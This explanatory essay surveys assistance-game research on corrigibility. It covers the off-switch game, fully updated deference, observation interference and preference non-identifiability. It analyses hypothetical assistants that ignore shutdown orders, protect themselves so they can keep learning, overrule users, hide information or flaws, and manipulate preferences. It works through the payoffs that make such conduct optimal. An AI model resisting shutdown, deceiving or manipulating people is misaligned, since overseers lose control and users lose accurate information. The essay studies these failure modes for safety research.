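Rewarding the assistant for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is large, an assistant that is working properly will shut down too, and the human gets nothing from it. A more careful scheme, called utility indifference, gives the assistant a reward equal to what it would have expected to receive if it had carried on. In Carey's version, the assistant then accepts the button if avoiding it has any disadvantage, but avoids it if there is any small benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else. Whether the stop works would therefore depend on small details of the environment.

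Carey also found a way to defeat the ten-order test. Suppose the human can take a good action or a bad one, and a bug makes the assistant treat them as the same action. Because the assistant sees her take this one action every time, it predicts her perfectly and passes the test. When it takes over, it performs the bad version forever. If the good action was shutting down, the assistant has learned to ignore shutdown orders.

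He concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that people can verify, and that the assistant should have a slight incentive to preserve that module even if the rest of its code is wrong. He thinks designers could build this into an assistance game. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a related approach and makes deference a separate goal from the task.

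### When there is nothing left to learn

A learning assistant can become hard to correct even if it has no bugs. Suppose Alice ordered a quiet hotel on each of her first twenty trips and has now developed a taste for nightlife. The assistant from the first example, which assumes that her preference never changes, will treat her first order for a central hotel as one of her usual mistakes and overrule it, along with the next eighteen. The odds return to even only at her twentieth such order.

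Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Carey's research, call a general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off.

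This rules out blue. If the AI picks one of the other two theories, it has a 50 percent chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the value it could achieve if it knew the right theory. If the programmers would achieve more than half of that value after switching it off, accepting shutdown is better than guessing. With a million theories instead of two, they would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, so uncertainty seems to give the AI a strong reason to defer.

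But the AI can instead refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right and then act on it, which gets it nearly all the value. Yudkowsky adds that the AI would stop deferring once it expects no further useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to protect itself now.

Disobedience is arguably harmless if the AI's model of people is right. An assistant that knows Alice's preferences overrules only her mistakes, as in the limit that Milli and colleagues describe, so any further influence she kept would only let her harm herself by accident. In the discussion below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a blog post about how assistance games respond to small changes in their assumptions, a contributor to the post accepts this but gives an example of what happens when the model is wrong. If the AI is wrongly convinced that you love vanilla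 ice cream, asking for chocolate will not change its mind, though it might have if the AI were still uncertain. The AI may instead decide that you have a bias against admitting to such plain tastes.

Russell, whose exchange with Yudkowsky appears in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, thinks MIRI's example misrepresents the proposal. An AI can become certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero at the start, which he says should never happen. If the designers exclude the true reward function but include one close enough to give people 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, people will probably still be much better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would end up far from human values once the AI had seen all the evidence. An AI with a perfect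 rule would do what people want, but it still would not let them edit the rule.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* does not take a side and treats the main question as whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The results on wrong models of human error count against Russell on this question. His 99.9 percent describes how well things turn out, and a nearly correct model of people does not guarantee that outcome, as Skalse and Abate showed for assistants that allow for every possible reward function. Giving the true reward function a positive probability is not enough either, since the assistant that misread Alice's dinners did that too.

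These results show that good behavior is not guaranteed, but they don't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that every rule we could write down would end up far from human values.

Russell also argues that the off-switch theorem applies to the option of continuing to observe. He sees no problem with observing if it is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the AI cannot be sure that people will allow it and should give them the chance to switch it off. But this argument relies on the version of the theorem that assumes a perfectly rational human, so it does not cover an AI that is nearly sure of its plan and expects the human to make mistakes.

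Both sides treat a shutdown order mainly as evidence about what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between a history in which it tried to evade an order and one in which it didn't. In an assistance game, designers could represent this with a penalty for overruling Alice, say because she minds being overruled even when she is wrong. If the penalty were 3, the assistant would overrule her only when it expected to gain more than 3. The assistant would then still defer to her in some cases after it had finished learning, but only if designers remembered to include the penalty among the features, and a large enough expected gain would still outweigh it.

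### Repeated play, long plans and costly questions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes three assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time: the assistant plays only once, the human is rational, and asking her carries no penalty.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives an example of a repeated game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. Action *a* is worth −1 each time and action *b* is worth 1, but the assistant does not know these values. It proposes *a* in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. In a single-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment and propose *b* in the next round, because it has learned from the order only that *a* is bad, and *b* might be good.

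The post fixes this by letting her say "wait" as well as "shut down". A rational human would say "wait" if *b* was worth trying, so "shut down" now means that there is nothing left to try, and the assistant has no reason to stay on. But if she sometimes says "shut down" when she should have said "wait", *b* might still be good. Staying on and asking again carries no penalty in this game, so the assistant again has a reason to ignore the order.

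People are also more likely to make mistakes about long plans than about single actions. A plan for many rounds may contain branches that depend on later answers. The post argues that errors will grow with the plan's length, making the assistant more willing to disregard a shutdown order. If the assistant assumed that people never err, it would defer to them again, but, as before, its inferences would be less reliable. The post suggests that people should approve only plans that ask for permission before each small step, because small steps are easier to judge.

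A commenter doubts that people can safely judge an AI's actions in small steps. If they had to approve each bit that the AI sent over the internet, every decision would be tiny, but they would have no idea what they were approving. One of the post's authors agrees and adds that there is no obvious right size for a step, since "make paperclips" could mean running a factory or bending one piece of wire. Errors also accumulate. Someone who judges each step correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred steps.

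Frequent approval also takes time and effort. The post's example is a household robot that asks whether it should shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. Such a robot would be safe and nearly useless. An optimal assistant would therefore sometimes act without asking, though it might still stop if told to. According to the post, it is unclear whether this counts as corrigible. This behavior also seems to be what most people would want from an assistant.

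The post ends with the fairly hopeful suggestion that corrigibility may fail gracefully. In its examples, assistants that ignore a shutdown order tend to pause, gather information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that prompted the order. The post therefore proposes treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and looking for a range of behavior that is safe enough.

This fairly describes the assistant that idles for a round and then proposes *b*, but not Carey's faulty assistant, which carries out the plan the human tried to stop and loses 50. The assistant that proposes *b* has correct beliefs about what her order means, so it has good reason to avoid what she rejected. An assistant that has decided her order was a mistake has no reason to avoid the plan, so its failure is unlikely to be graceful.

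The commenter who raised the problem of small steps thinks the post puts too much weight on rationality and too little on misspecification. The commenter argues that things are still mostly fine with irrational people if the assistant knows exactly how they are irrational and has not excluded their real values, but that problems arise when the human model or the prior is wrong. The author who replied agrees that this is a severe problem. Cognitive scientists could build better models of people, or designers could make assistants that tolerate errors in the model, perhaps by using several models at once. The author prefers the second approach because eliminating every error seems impossible.

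The commenter is right about how well off people end up, but "mostly fine" leaves out a loss of control. An assistant with a perfect model of an irrational Alice serves her well and overrules her whenever she errs. An assistant with a wrong model overrules her just as readily, and she cannot tell from its behavior which one she has. If Alice were perfectly rational and the assistant knew it, she would still be protected against a bad prior, unless that prior ruled out her real tastes. Human error gives the assistant reasons to disobey, and some of those reasons are false when its model is misspecified.

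The commenter also argues that assistance games offer only one level of correction. Alice can correct the assistant's beliefs about which hotels she likes, but no move in the game lets her correct its beliefs about how often she makes mistakes. If she tries to tell the assistant it is wrong about this, it will interpret what she says using the same human model.

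## Asking questions and shaping what the human sees

Alice does not have to wait for a mistake before she corrects the assistant, because the assistant can ask her what she wants beforehand. It gains by asking if

E[best expected reward after her answer] − best expected reward now > cost of asking

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the assistant has to book either a quiet hotel or a central one, and is 70 percent sure that Alice wants the quiet one. The right hotel is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, so booking the quiet hotel immediately is worth 7. If she always answers correctly, asking first raises this to 10. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, following her answer is worth 10 × (1 − ε), and the net value of the question is

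3 − 10ε − cost

This holds up to an ε of 30 percent. Beyond that, the assistant would book the quiet hotel whatever she said, because hearing "central" would not outweigh what it already believed. If answering reduces her payoff by the equivalent of 1, the assistant stops asking earlier, at 20 percent. For a noisily rational Alice, an error rate of 20 percent corresponds to a β of about 7, and 30 percent to a β of about 12.

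If the assistant knows how unreliable Alice is and asking doesn't lower the payoff, listening to her answer is never worse than acting alone, though deferring to her can be. Noise can reduce the value of her answer to zero, but no lower. The assistant therefore has a reason not to ask only if asking lowers the payoff, which matters most when little is at stake. If the right hotel were worth only 3, a perfect answer would add only 0.9, so the assistant would not ask if doing so lowered the payoff by 1.

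Noise can also make an assistant give up on asking too early. At an error rate of 30 percent, one answer adds nothing, because hearing "central" only makes the two hotels equally likely. But if the assistant asks twice, her errors are independent, and it books the central hotel only when she says "central" both times, it gets 7.84 on average. After subtracting 0.2 per question, that is still 0.44 more than it gets without asking. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure has this limitation.

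The assistant can use the same arithmetic to decide when to keep its options open. Suppose Alice cannot answer until tomorrow and the assistant has to book tonight. A fixed booking of the quiet hotel is worth 7. A booking that it can change tomorrow costs 1 more and is worth 9 − 10ε after that cost, so the assistant should choose it only if Alice's error rate ε is below 20 percent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies such delays in a game where the assistant learns nothing about the reward function until a set time and then learns it exactly. If the human's answer is not fully reliable, the assistant has less reason to preserve her options.

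Rohin Shah and colleagues made the general case for learning and acting at the same time in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). An assistant that learns a reward function before it acts may spend effort on details that never matter. One that does both together can reduce its uncertainty where that affects its decisions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites the paper for this point. Nobody has to program the teaching and learning separately, because they emerge from playing the game optimally.

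Shah and colleagues treat the human as part of the assistant's environment and assume that a fixed rule determines her behavior from her reward function. This reduces the two-player game to a planning problem for the assistant alone. The rule can include biases, but the assistant has to know them in advance.

### Questions that reduce the wrong uncertainty

A common alternative is to ask whatever question reduces uncertainty most. Suppose the assistant is also completely unsure whether Alice prefers tea or coffee, and both hotels serve both drinks. Asking about drinks would resolve one bit of uncertainty, while asking about hotels would resolve only 0.88 bits, because the assistant already leans toward the quiet one. An assistant that maximizes information would ask about drinks first, although the answer could not change its booking.

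Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several remakes. A language model simulated the user, who had one version in mind. With a small model as the assistant, the approach that weighed each question's effect on the final answer reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after 5.6 questions on average. The approach that maximized information asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54.

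These differences are modest. Answering immediately scored 0.49, an ordinary reasoning agent scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions, and an agent that had seen the reference answer scored only 0.62. The advantage was clearer in simulated cooking tasks, where the assistant had to discover preferences such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of them with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, which satisfied 44 percent.

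Asking in advance is less valuable when the user can correct a wrong answer. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections and gave the assistant a generous word budget, its questions per conversation fell from 5.6 to 2.6, with 1.3 corrections. With the other methods they tested, the assistant asked more questions when corrections were possible. Relying on corrections makes sense for a trivia question, but not for an action that nobody can undo.

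They also tested an inattentive user who didn't answer a fifth of the questions, giving replies like "I don't remember exactly." The assistant's model of the user did not account for this, but its answers were still at least about as accurate as those of the other methods. This is a fairly easy test, because a user who says she doesn't remember gives no false information. If Alice does that, the assistant's beliefs don't change and it books the quiet hotel. But if she answers wrongly 40 percent of the time and the assistant trusts her completely, it will ask, follow her answer and get 6 minus the penalty for asking, when it could have got 7 by not asking.

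### Three ways to draw the wrong lesson

In 2016, participants in a series of colloquia at MIRI looked for kinds of human irrationality that would break an assistance game. They accepted that an assistant would still learn the right reward function from a noisily rational or slightly biased person. Their three counterexamples involve an assistant that can predict what a person will do but interprets her behavior as though she were playing her part in the game perfectly.

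The first example concerns a person who chooses in circles, as people sometimes do with gambles. When shown two options at a time, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The assistant considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, and under the other these values are reversed. A is worth 0 under both. The assistant decides which options to show her, and showing all three carries a penalty of 1.

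| Options shown | Expected reward if she chose perfectly | What she in fact chooses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 10 | B |
| A and B | 7.5 | A |
| A and C | 7.5 | C |
| A, B and C | 9 | A, B or C, in the proportions 1:2:3 |

The assistant shows her B and C. She takes B, and the assistant concludes that B is the option worth 10. If it had shown her all three, she would most likely have taken C, and it would have concluded the opposite. Showing her A and B would have revealed that something was wrong, because she would have taken A, which is worthless under both hypotheses. But the assistant expects less value from that menu, so it has no reason to try it.

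An assistant that applies Bayes' rule consistently cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction. The average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, equals its current belief. The assistant in the example violates this condition. It can predict that she will take B and knows what it will conclude when she does, so it can control its conclusion by choosing which options to offer her.

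With an accurate model of her behavior, the assistant avoids this mistake. It knows she will take B from that pair under either reward function, so it learns nothing from her choice and stays at 50 percent. However, it still controls what she gets. If it shows her B and C, she takes B, and if it shows her A and C, she takes C. The assistant expects each to be worth 7.5. It cannot learn from her choices which menu is better for her, and neither reward function describes someone who would take A over B.

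The second counterexample is a person who wants to solve a hard puzzle but needs a hint. Suppose solving it is worth 10 to her if she cares about it, the assistant thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she does, and giving a hint reduces the payoff by 1. An assistant that assumes she plays perfectly thinks she could solve the puzzle without help, so it sees no benefit in a hint. When she gives up, it concludes that she never wanted to solve it. An accurate model of her fixes this completely, because the assistant knows she cannot solve the puzzle alone, values the hint at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and gives it to her.

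In the third, the assistant builds a house, and the human either approves it or has it torn down. The assistant builds a flawless house 80 percent of the time, and it can hide any flaws so well that she never notices them. An approved house is normally worth 10 to her and a rejected one 0. But the assistant is unsure how she feels about manipulation. Either an approved house with hidden flaws is worth −100 to her, or she enjoys being manipulated and any approved house built this way is worth 11.

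| What the assistant does | Expected reward if she minds | Expected reward if she enjoys it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves flaws visible | 8 | 8 |
| Hides flaws, and she sees through it | 8 | 11 |
| Hides flaws, and she is fooled | −12 | 11 |

(In the original version, the loss of 100 applies to every approved house built this way, including flawless ones. A person who minded and saw through it would then reject them all, and hiding flaws would pay only if the assistant was already at least 73 percent sure that she enjoyed it.)

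Hiding a house's flaws fools the human, and she approves every house. But an assistant that expects her to play perfectly thinks she will notice the trick and, if she minds it, reject a flawed house. Hiding flaws therefore looks at least as good to the assistant as leaving them visible. The first time she approves a flawed house, the assistant concludes that she must enjoy being manipulated.

An assistant with an accurate model knows that it would fool her, so it doesn't treat her approval as evidence of how she feels about manipulation. If it thinks she is equally likely to enjoy manipulation or not, hiding flaws is worth −0.5 and leaving them visible is worth 8, so it builds honestly. But it would hide them if it were more than 87 percent sure that she enjoyed manipulation. If that belief were wrong, her approvals would never correct it, and knowing what she fails to notice would make the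 assistant better at fooling her. It would have to find out how she feels some other way, such as asking her before it built anything.

These objections count more against treating people as perfect players than against assistance games in general, because designers who know that a person needs hints or misses hidden flaws can include this in Shah and colleagues' rule for how she behaves.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

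Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant gains only if the outcome is good for the person, whereas an assistant trained to win approval gains by looking good. However, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant can share a person's goals exactly and still do best by hiding things from her.

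They say that an assistant interferes with observations if it picks an action that leaves the human with less information than another action with the same effects and immediate reward. One observation gives less information than another if someone who had the fuller observation could reproduce the poorer one by discarding or scrambling parts of it, whatever the state of the world.

One of their examples supports the optimistic view. An assistant tries to install some software, which succeeds half the time, and can turn on a log that records whether the installation worked. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, she should not run it, and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only when the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns on the log, even though half the time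 it will reveal the assistant's own failure. It would still do so for a moderately noisy human, who at a β of 1 would average 0.25 with the log and −0.19 without it. Systems trained on human approval can instead have an incentive to hide their failures.

Even if the human is perfectly rational, the assistant may have a reason to hide things from her if it knows something she does not. In another example, she asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. If it cannot tell her, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version she picks will work.

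If the assistant could tell her which versions work, it would not need to shorten the list. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list is more useful to her than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing in this sense, although single actions may seem to hide something. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Real users seldom know their assistant's policy, so this is less reassuring in practice.

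An assistant can also hide the truth to find out what someone wants. Suppose Alice has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal about whether a computer specializes in graphics processing, and slightly about which company made its main processor. Neither computer specializes in graphics, so her choice would reveal only her slight preference about the company. The assistant will later choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for her. If it makes one of the first two look like a graphics computer, her choice will reveal her preference about graphics, which the assistant needs for the later decision.

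Suppose the slight preference is worth 1 and the strong one 10, and the assistant starts with no idea of either. If it shows her the truth, she gets 1 now and 5 on average later, or 6 in total. If it misleads her, she gets 0.5 now and 10 later, or 10.5 in total. Showing her the truth and asking about graphics computers would give 11 minus the value of the time and effort the question takes. Asking is therefore best if that value is less than 0.5, and above that the assistant does better by tricking her. Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive to mislead disappears if both sides can communicate freely, but they note that real communication takes time and effort. Designers could also count being misled as a loss in the reward function. In this example, a loss greater than 4.5 would rule out the trick however much time and effort asking took.

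### Hiding the stakes from a noisy human

Noisy rationality creates a separate incentive, even if the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't and doesn't need to learn her preferences. In Emmons and colleagues' example, the human has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

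A rational human would get 4 on average either way. A noisily rational one with a β of 1 does slightly better with the summary:

| What she reads | Chance of choosing correctly if the better setting is worth 1 | If it is worth 7 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 73% | 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98% | 98% | 3.93 |

In the model, she does worse with the manual because she can see from it when little is at stake, and she then chooses carelessly. Emmons and colleagues explain the result by saying that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misread, but their formula has no term for how hard a text is to read. With the summary, she treats a decision worth 1 as though it were worth 4. If she erred at a constant rate, she would average the same with either text, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer the summary. Noisily rational people make fewer mistakes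 when more is at stake, which helped to preserve deference but also gives the assistant a reason to hide the stakes.

More noise can also remove this incentive. With these payoffs, the manual becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 1.3. At a β of 4, she gets 3.26 with the manual and 2.92 with the summary, because she often errs even when 4 is at stake, and knowing that the better setting is worth 7 makes her less likely to err. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every noise level there is some game in which the assistant should hide information, but do not claim that such games are common.

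They also simulated a shopping game in which a human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number for each product and tends to choose a product where it is high. The assistant sees the second number for two of the products and can hide any of the five.

If the shopper chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, which makes the choice for her. Her average reward is then about 1.21, compared with 1 if it hides none. As she becomes more rational, hiding products wastes more of what she knows. A perfectly rational shopper gets 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with one product hidden, and 1.33 again with two hidden. The more second numbers the assistant can see, the more products it is worth hiding. If it sees none, hiding any product lowers her reward.

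The assistant's control over a very noisy shopper parallels its decision to bypass an unreliable Alice in the off-switch game. The shopper still formally makes the final choice, so an observer who checked only whether the assistant respected her decision would find nothing wrong. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a future system could tell users when it is withholding something and let them override that decision.

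### Proposals that are hard to judge

A person may also refuse a good proposal because checking it is too much work. A programmer might accept a small patch but reject a sweeping rewrite that she would have liked if she had had the time to read it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this to the noisy model of acceptance:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gain − ρ × difficulty)/β))

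The gain is how much better the proposal is than what she already has. The difficulty increases with the size of the change, and ρ measures how strongly difficulty deters this particular person.

Suppose a change of size t is worth t to her and has a difficulty of t². If ρ is 0.5 and β is 1, she is more likely than not to accept changes smaller than 2 and to reject larger ones. A change of size 3 is worth 3 to her, but she accepts it only 18 percent of the time. An assistant that ignored difficulty would take her refusals as evidence that she disliked the change.

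To learn ρ, the assistant should make proposals that the person will probably refuse. Very small changes reveal little because ρ hardly affects her response to them, and very large ones reveal little because she refuses them almost regardless of ρ. In this example, the most informative change has a size of about 3, well beyond the point where she becomes unlikely to accept. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person is always more likely to reject the most informative proposal than accept it.

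One study tested an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and takes into account what it would learn from the first response. In one simulated task, good proposals were hard to evaluate and easy ones did not lead far enough. The assistant got the simulated user to her goal 52 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for an assistant that learned about her in the same way but planned only one proposal ahead. When proposals were easy to evaluate, planning further ahead gave no advantage. In a second task, planning two proposals ahead helped only if the assistant expected to revise its beliefs after the first response. It succeeded 82 percent of the time with that expectation and 56 percent without it.

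All of these simulated users followed the formula exactly, and the assistant knew the formula and had to estimate only its parameters. With a real person, it would be harder to tell whether she refused a proposal because she didn't want it or because she couldn't check it. The assistant also has two reasons to make smaller proposals. They are easier for her to judge, which protects her, but she is also more likely to accept them. An assistant that is wrong about what she wants could therefore use a series of small steps to lead her to an outcome she would have refused if it had been proposed all at once.

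## Whether inconsistent behavior determines any reward function

The assistant can't learn anything from Alice's refusals without an assumption about how she decides. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell's short statement of his approach, makes human behavior the ultimate source of information about what people want. It adds that designers can extend assistance games to imperfectly rational people. But someone still has to supply the model of their imperfections, because a theorem shows that the assistant can't learn both that model and what people want from their behavior alone.

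### One behavior, every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever process turns her reward function into behavior, so it contains all her skill, bias and confusion. Her behavior π specifies what she would do in every possible situation, and

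p(R) = π

The observer tries to infer a human's reward function R from her policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so it can learn nothing more by watching her.

Every reward function R fits a human's policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives. If Alice orders fries every night, she may love fries and order what she loves, she may love salad and give in to temptation, or she may care only about stamps and order fries out of habit.

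Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, in which two reward functions may lead a rational person along the same route through a maze. An observer can tell the two apart by watching her in other mazes. But watching her in more mazes does not help to separate the planner from the reward, because π already specifies what she does in every maze.

An assistant that uses Bayes' rule needs a human model that includes how likely each planner is, because the probability of the human's behavior given a reward function depends on it. The assistant cannot infer these probabilities from behavior alone. If it treated all planners as equally likely, every reward function would predict her behavior equally well, and the assistant would learn nothing about her reward function from it.

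Armstrong and Mindermann also show how badly an assistant could do if it picked a reward function anyway. Regret is how far the assistant's result falls short of the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the human's behavior.

The reason is that if R fits the behavior, so does −R. The better a course of action is under R, the worse it is under −R, so its regrets under the two always add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results under R. At least one of those regrets must be half the difference or more. If a hotel is worth either 30 or −30 to Alice, booking it and not booking it each risk a regret of 30. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 15 in both cases, and no choice has a lower worst-case regret. A sensible guess about Alice may well be right,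 but her behavior cannot confirm it.

### Why simple explanations do not help

Many theories usually fit any set of data, and scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same remedy. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

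| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her behavior whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always errs |

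Given a program for Alice's behavior, each of these three explanations takes only a few more lines to write. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because applying its planner to its reward function produces her behavior. The three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not change this.

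Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a person's reward function from its negative. Suppose we take the explanation that sensible people would give of Alice's behavior, reverse the sign of her reward function, and have the planner reverse it back before it starts. Her behavior stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

These arguments show that absurd explanations are at least competitive with the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, which they argue for but do not prove. It would have to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about this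 both across and within cultures, and change their own minds. If the conjecture is true, a standard simplicity prior strongly favors absurd explanations. It halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length, so a sensible explanation 20 bits longer than an absurd one starts out about a million times less probable. Both predict the same behavior, so no observation can change that ratio.

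This argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. If the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes pages, the sensible one is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward function, have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

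In most uses of simplicity, the language in which explanations are written matters less as data accumulates, because changing it alters their lengths by at most a fixed amount, which enough evidence outweighs. Here evidence can't outweigh that difference, so the choice of language can determine the answer however much data there is. A language with short words for hunger, temptation and regret might favor a sensible explanation of Alice's dinners, but only because its designers had built their own view of people into it.

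Armstrong and Mindermann call such a view a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the planner or the reward function that observation cannot establish and that lets an observer choose between explanations. They give the example of a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than her opponent's, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. If we could read the program in her head, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from his manner, but we would still have to assume that the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean.

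Any human model that designers build into an assistance game, including noisy rationality, is a normative assumption. Behavior can rule out some of these models, since no reward function would make a noisily rational person reliably choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But several models may fit the same behavior, and behavior cannot show which of them is right.

### Reading one press of the switch

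The same ambiguity affects the off-switch game. Suppose Alice presses the switch when the assistant proposes a hotel.

| How the assistant reads Alice | What her press implies | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The hotel is worth less than 0 to her | Defers |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite reward | The hotel is worth more than 0 to her | Resists |
| Indifferent to her reward | Nothing about the hotel | Treats the press like lightning and follows its earlier estimate |

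Real people are surely not anti-rational, but the assistant cannot learn that from behavior alone, so it may give that reading some probability q. If its estimate of the hotel is the same under both readings, it expects approval with probability 1 − q for a good hotel and q for a bad one. A person who errs at a constant rate of q would produce exactly the same probabilities, so

Δ = min(G, L) − q(G + L)

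For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, the assistant therefore stops asking once q is above the familiar 1.2 percent, even if Alice has never made a mistake. Since it expected her to like the hotel, it takes a refusal as a sign that she may be anti-rational. The indifferent reading does about half as much damage. If an indifferent Alice would press the switch half the time, the assistant can give that reading a probability of up to 2.4 percent and still gain by asking. (If she also had a reward of 0 for everything, the reading would do no damage, because no choice could be better or worse for her.)

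An assistant can use Alice's choices to judge whether she is rational or anti-rational if it knows something about people's tastes from another source. For example, if it knows that a rational Alice would approve 90 percent of these hotels and an anti-rational Alice only 10 percent, seeing her approve one hotel would lower q, the probability that she is anti-rational, from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

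If everything the assistant believes about her tastes comes from watching her, each reading brings its own estimate of the hotel. The hotels that the rational Alice loves are the ones that the anti-rational Alice hates. With probability q on the mirror image, waiting is worth (1 − 2q)G and acting is worth (1 − 2q)(G − L), so as long as q is below one half

Δ = (1 − 2q) × min(G, L)

The incentive shrinks but does not reverse, which is a milder result than the theorem might suggest. This helps little if the assistant relies on simplicity, because it would then regard Alice and her mirror image as about equally likely, which puts q near one half and Δ near zero.

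A planner that is rational about hotels and anti-rational about off switches is harder to rule out. Hotel bookings provide no evidence against it, however many the assistant observes, so the assistant must assume that people do not become anti-rational when they reach for the switch.

The explanation that Alice always wants to do exactly what she does creates the opposite problem. An assistant that accepted it would always obey her, even when she was mistaken, because whatever she did would be right by definition. If it tricked her into approving a hotel, it would conclude that she wanted the hotel.

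Armstrong and Mindermann use planners to describe this kind of manipulation. They say an assistant overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behavior serves that function badly. They show that an assistant can have reason to do this even when it is almost sure what she wants. Suppose leaving Alice alone is worth 10. The assistant could instead make her crave something easy to provide, which would lower the value to 9.5 by her real reward function. If the assistant gives a 1 percent probability to a reward function under which satisfying the craving is worth 100, overriding her has an expected value of about 10.4.

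The assistant has a simpler reason to override an irrational person, which is to make her pursue her own reward function perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this "the darker side" of Milli and colleagues' argument that a robot should sometimes disobey. They note that their model has no way to represent a person's interest in governing herself.

### Assuming that people get obvious choices right

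Russell replies to Armstrong in Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), a podcast interview about his book of the same name. He grants that the chess champion Garry Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game. Kasparov would then have to decide so perversely that he kept playing the best moves, and he would have to celebrate the wins he didn't want. Philosophers have long discussed such reversals, which Donald Davidson treated under the name of radical interpretation.

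Russell thinks the word "preference" loses its meaning if we can say that people want the opposite of what they obviously choose. If someone resigns every time he can checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to say that he wants to win. If someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be "daft" to say that he wanted the coal. Russell therefore proposes assuming minimal rationality, which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. An observer can start with those cases and then move on to less obvious ones.

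This is also a normative assumption, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it does exclude the anti-rational and indifferent readings, at least for obvious choices. Russell says he and Armstrong probably differ only in emphasis.

It may also be enough for deference. Suppose the assistant knows only that Alice judges a hotel correctly if it is worth more than t or less than −t to her. To be safe, it supposes that she gets every other hotel wrong. For a range of −40 to 60, asking her is then worthwhile if

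8 − t²/100 > 0

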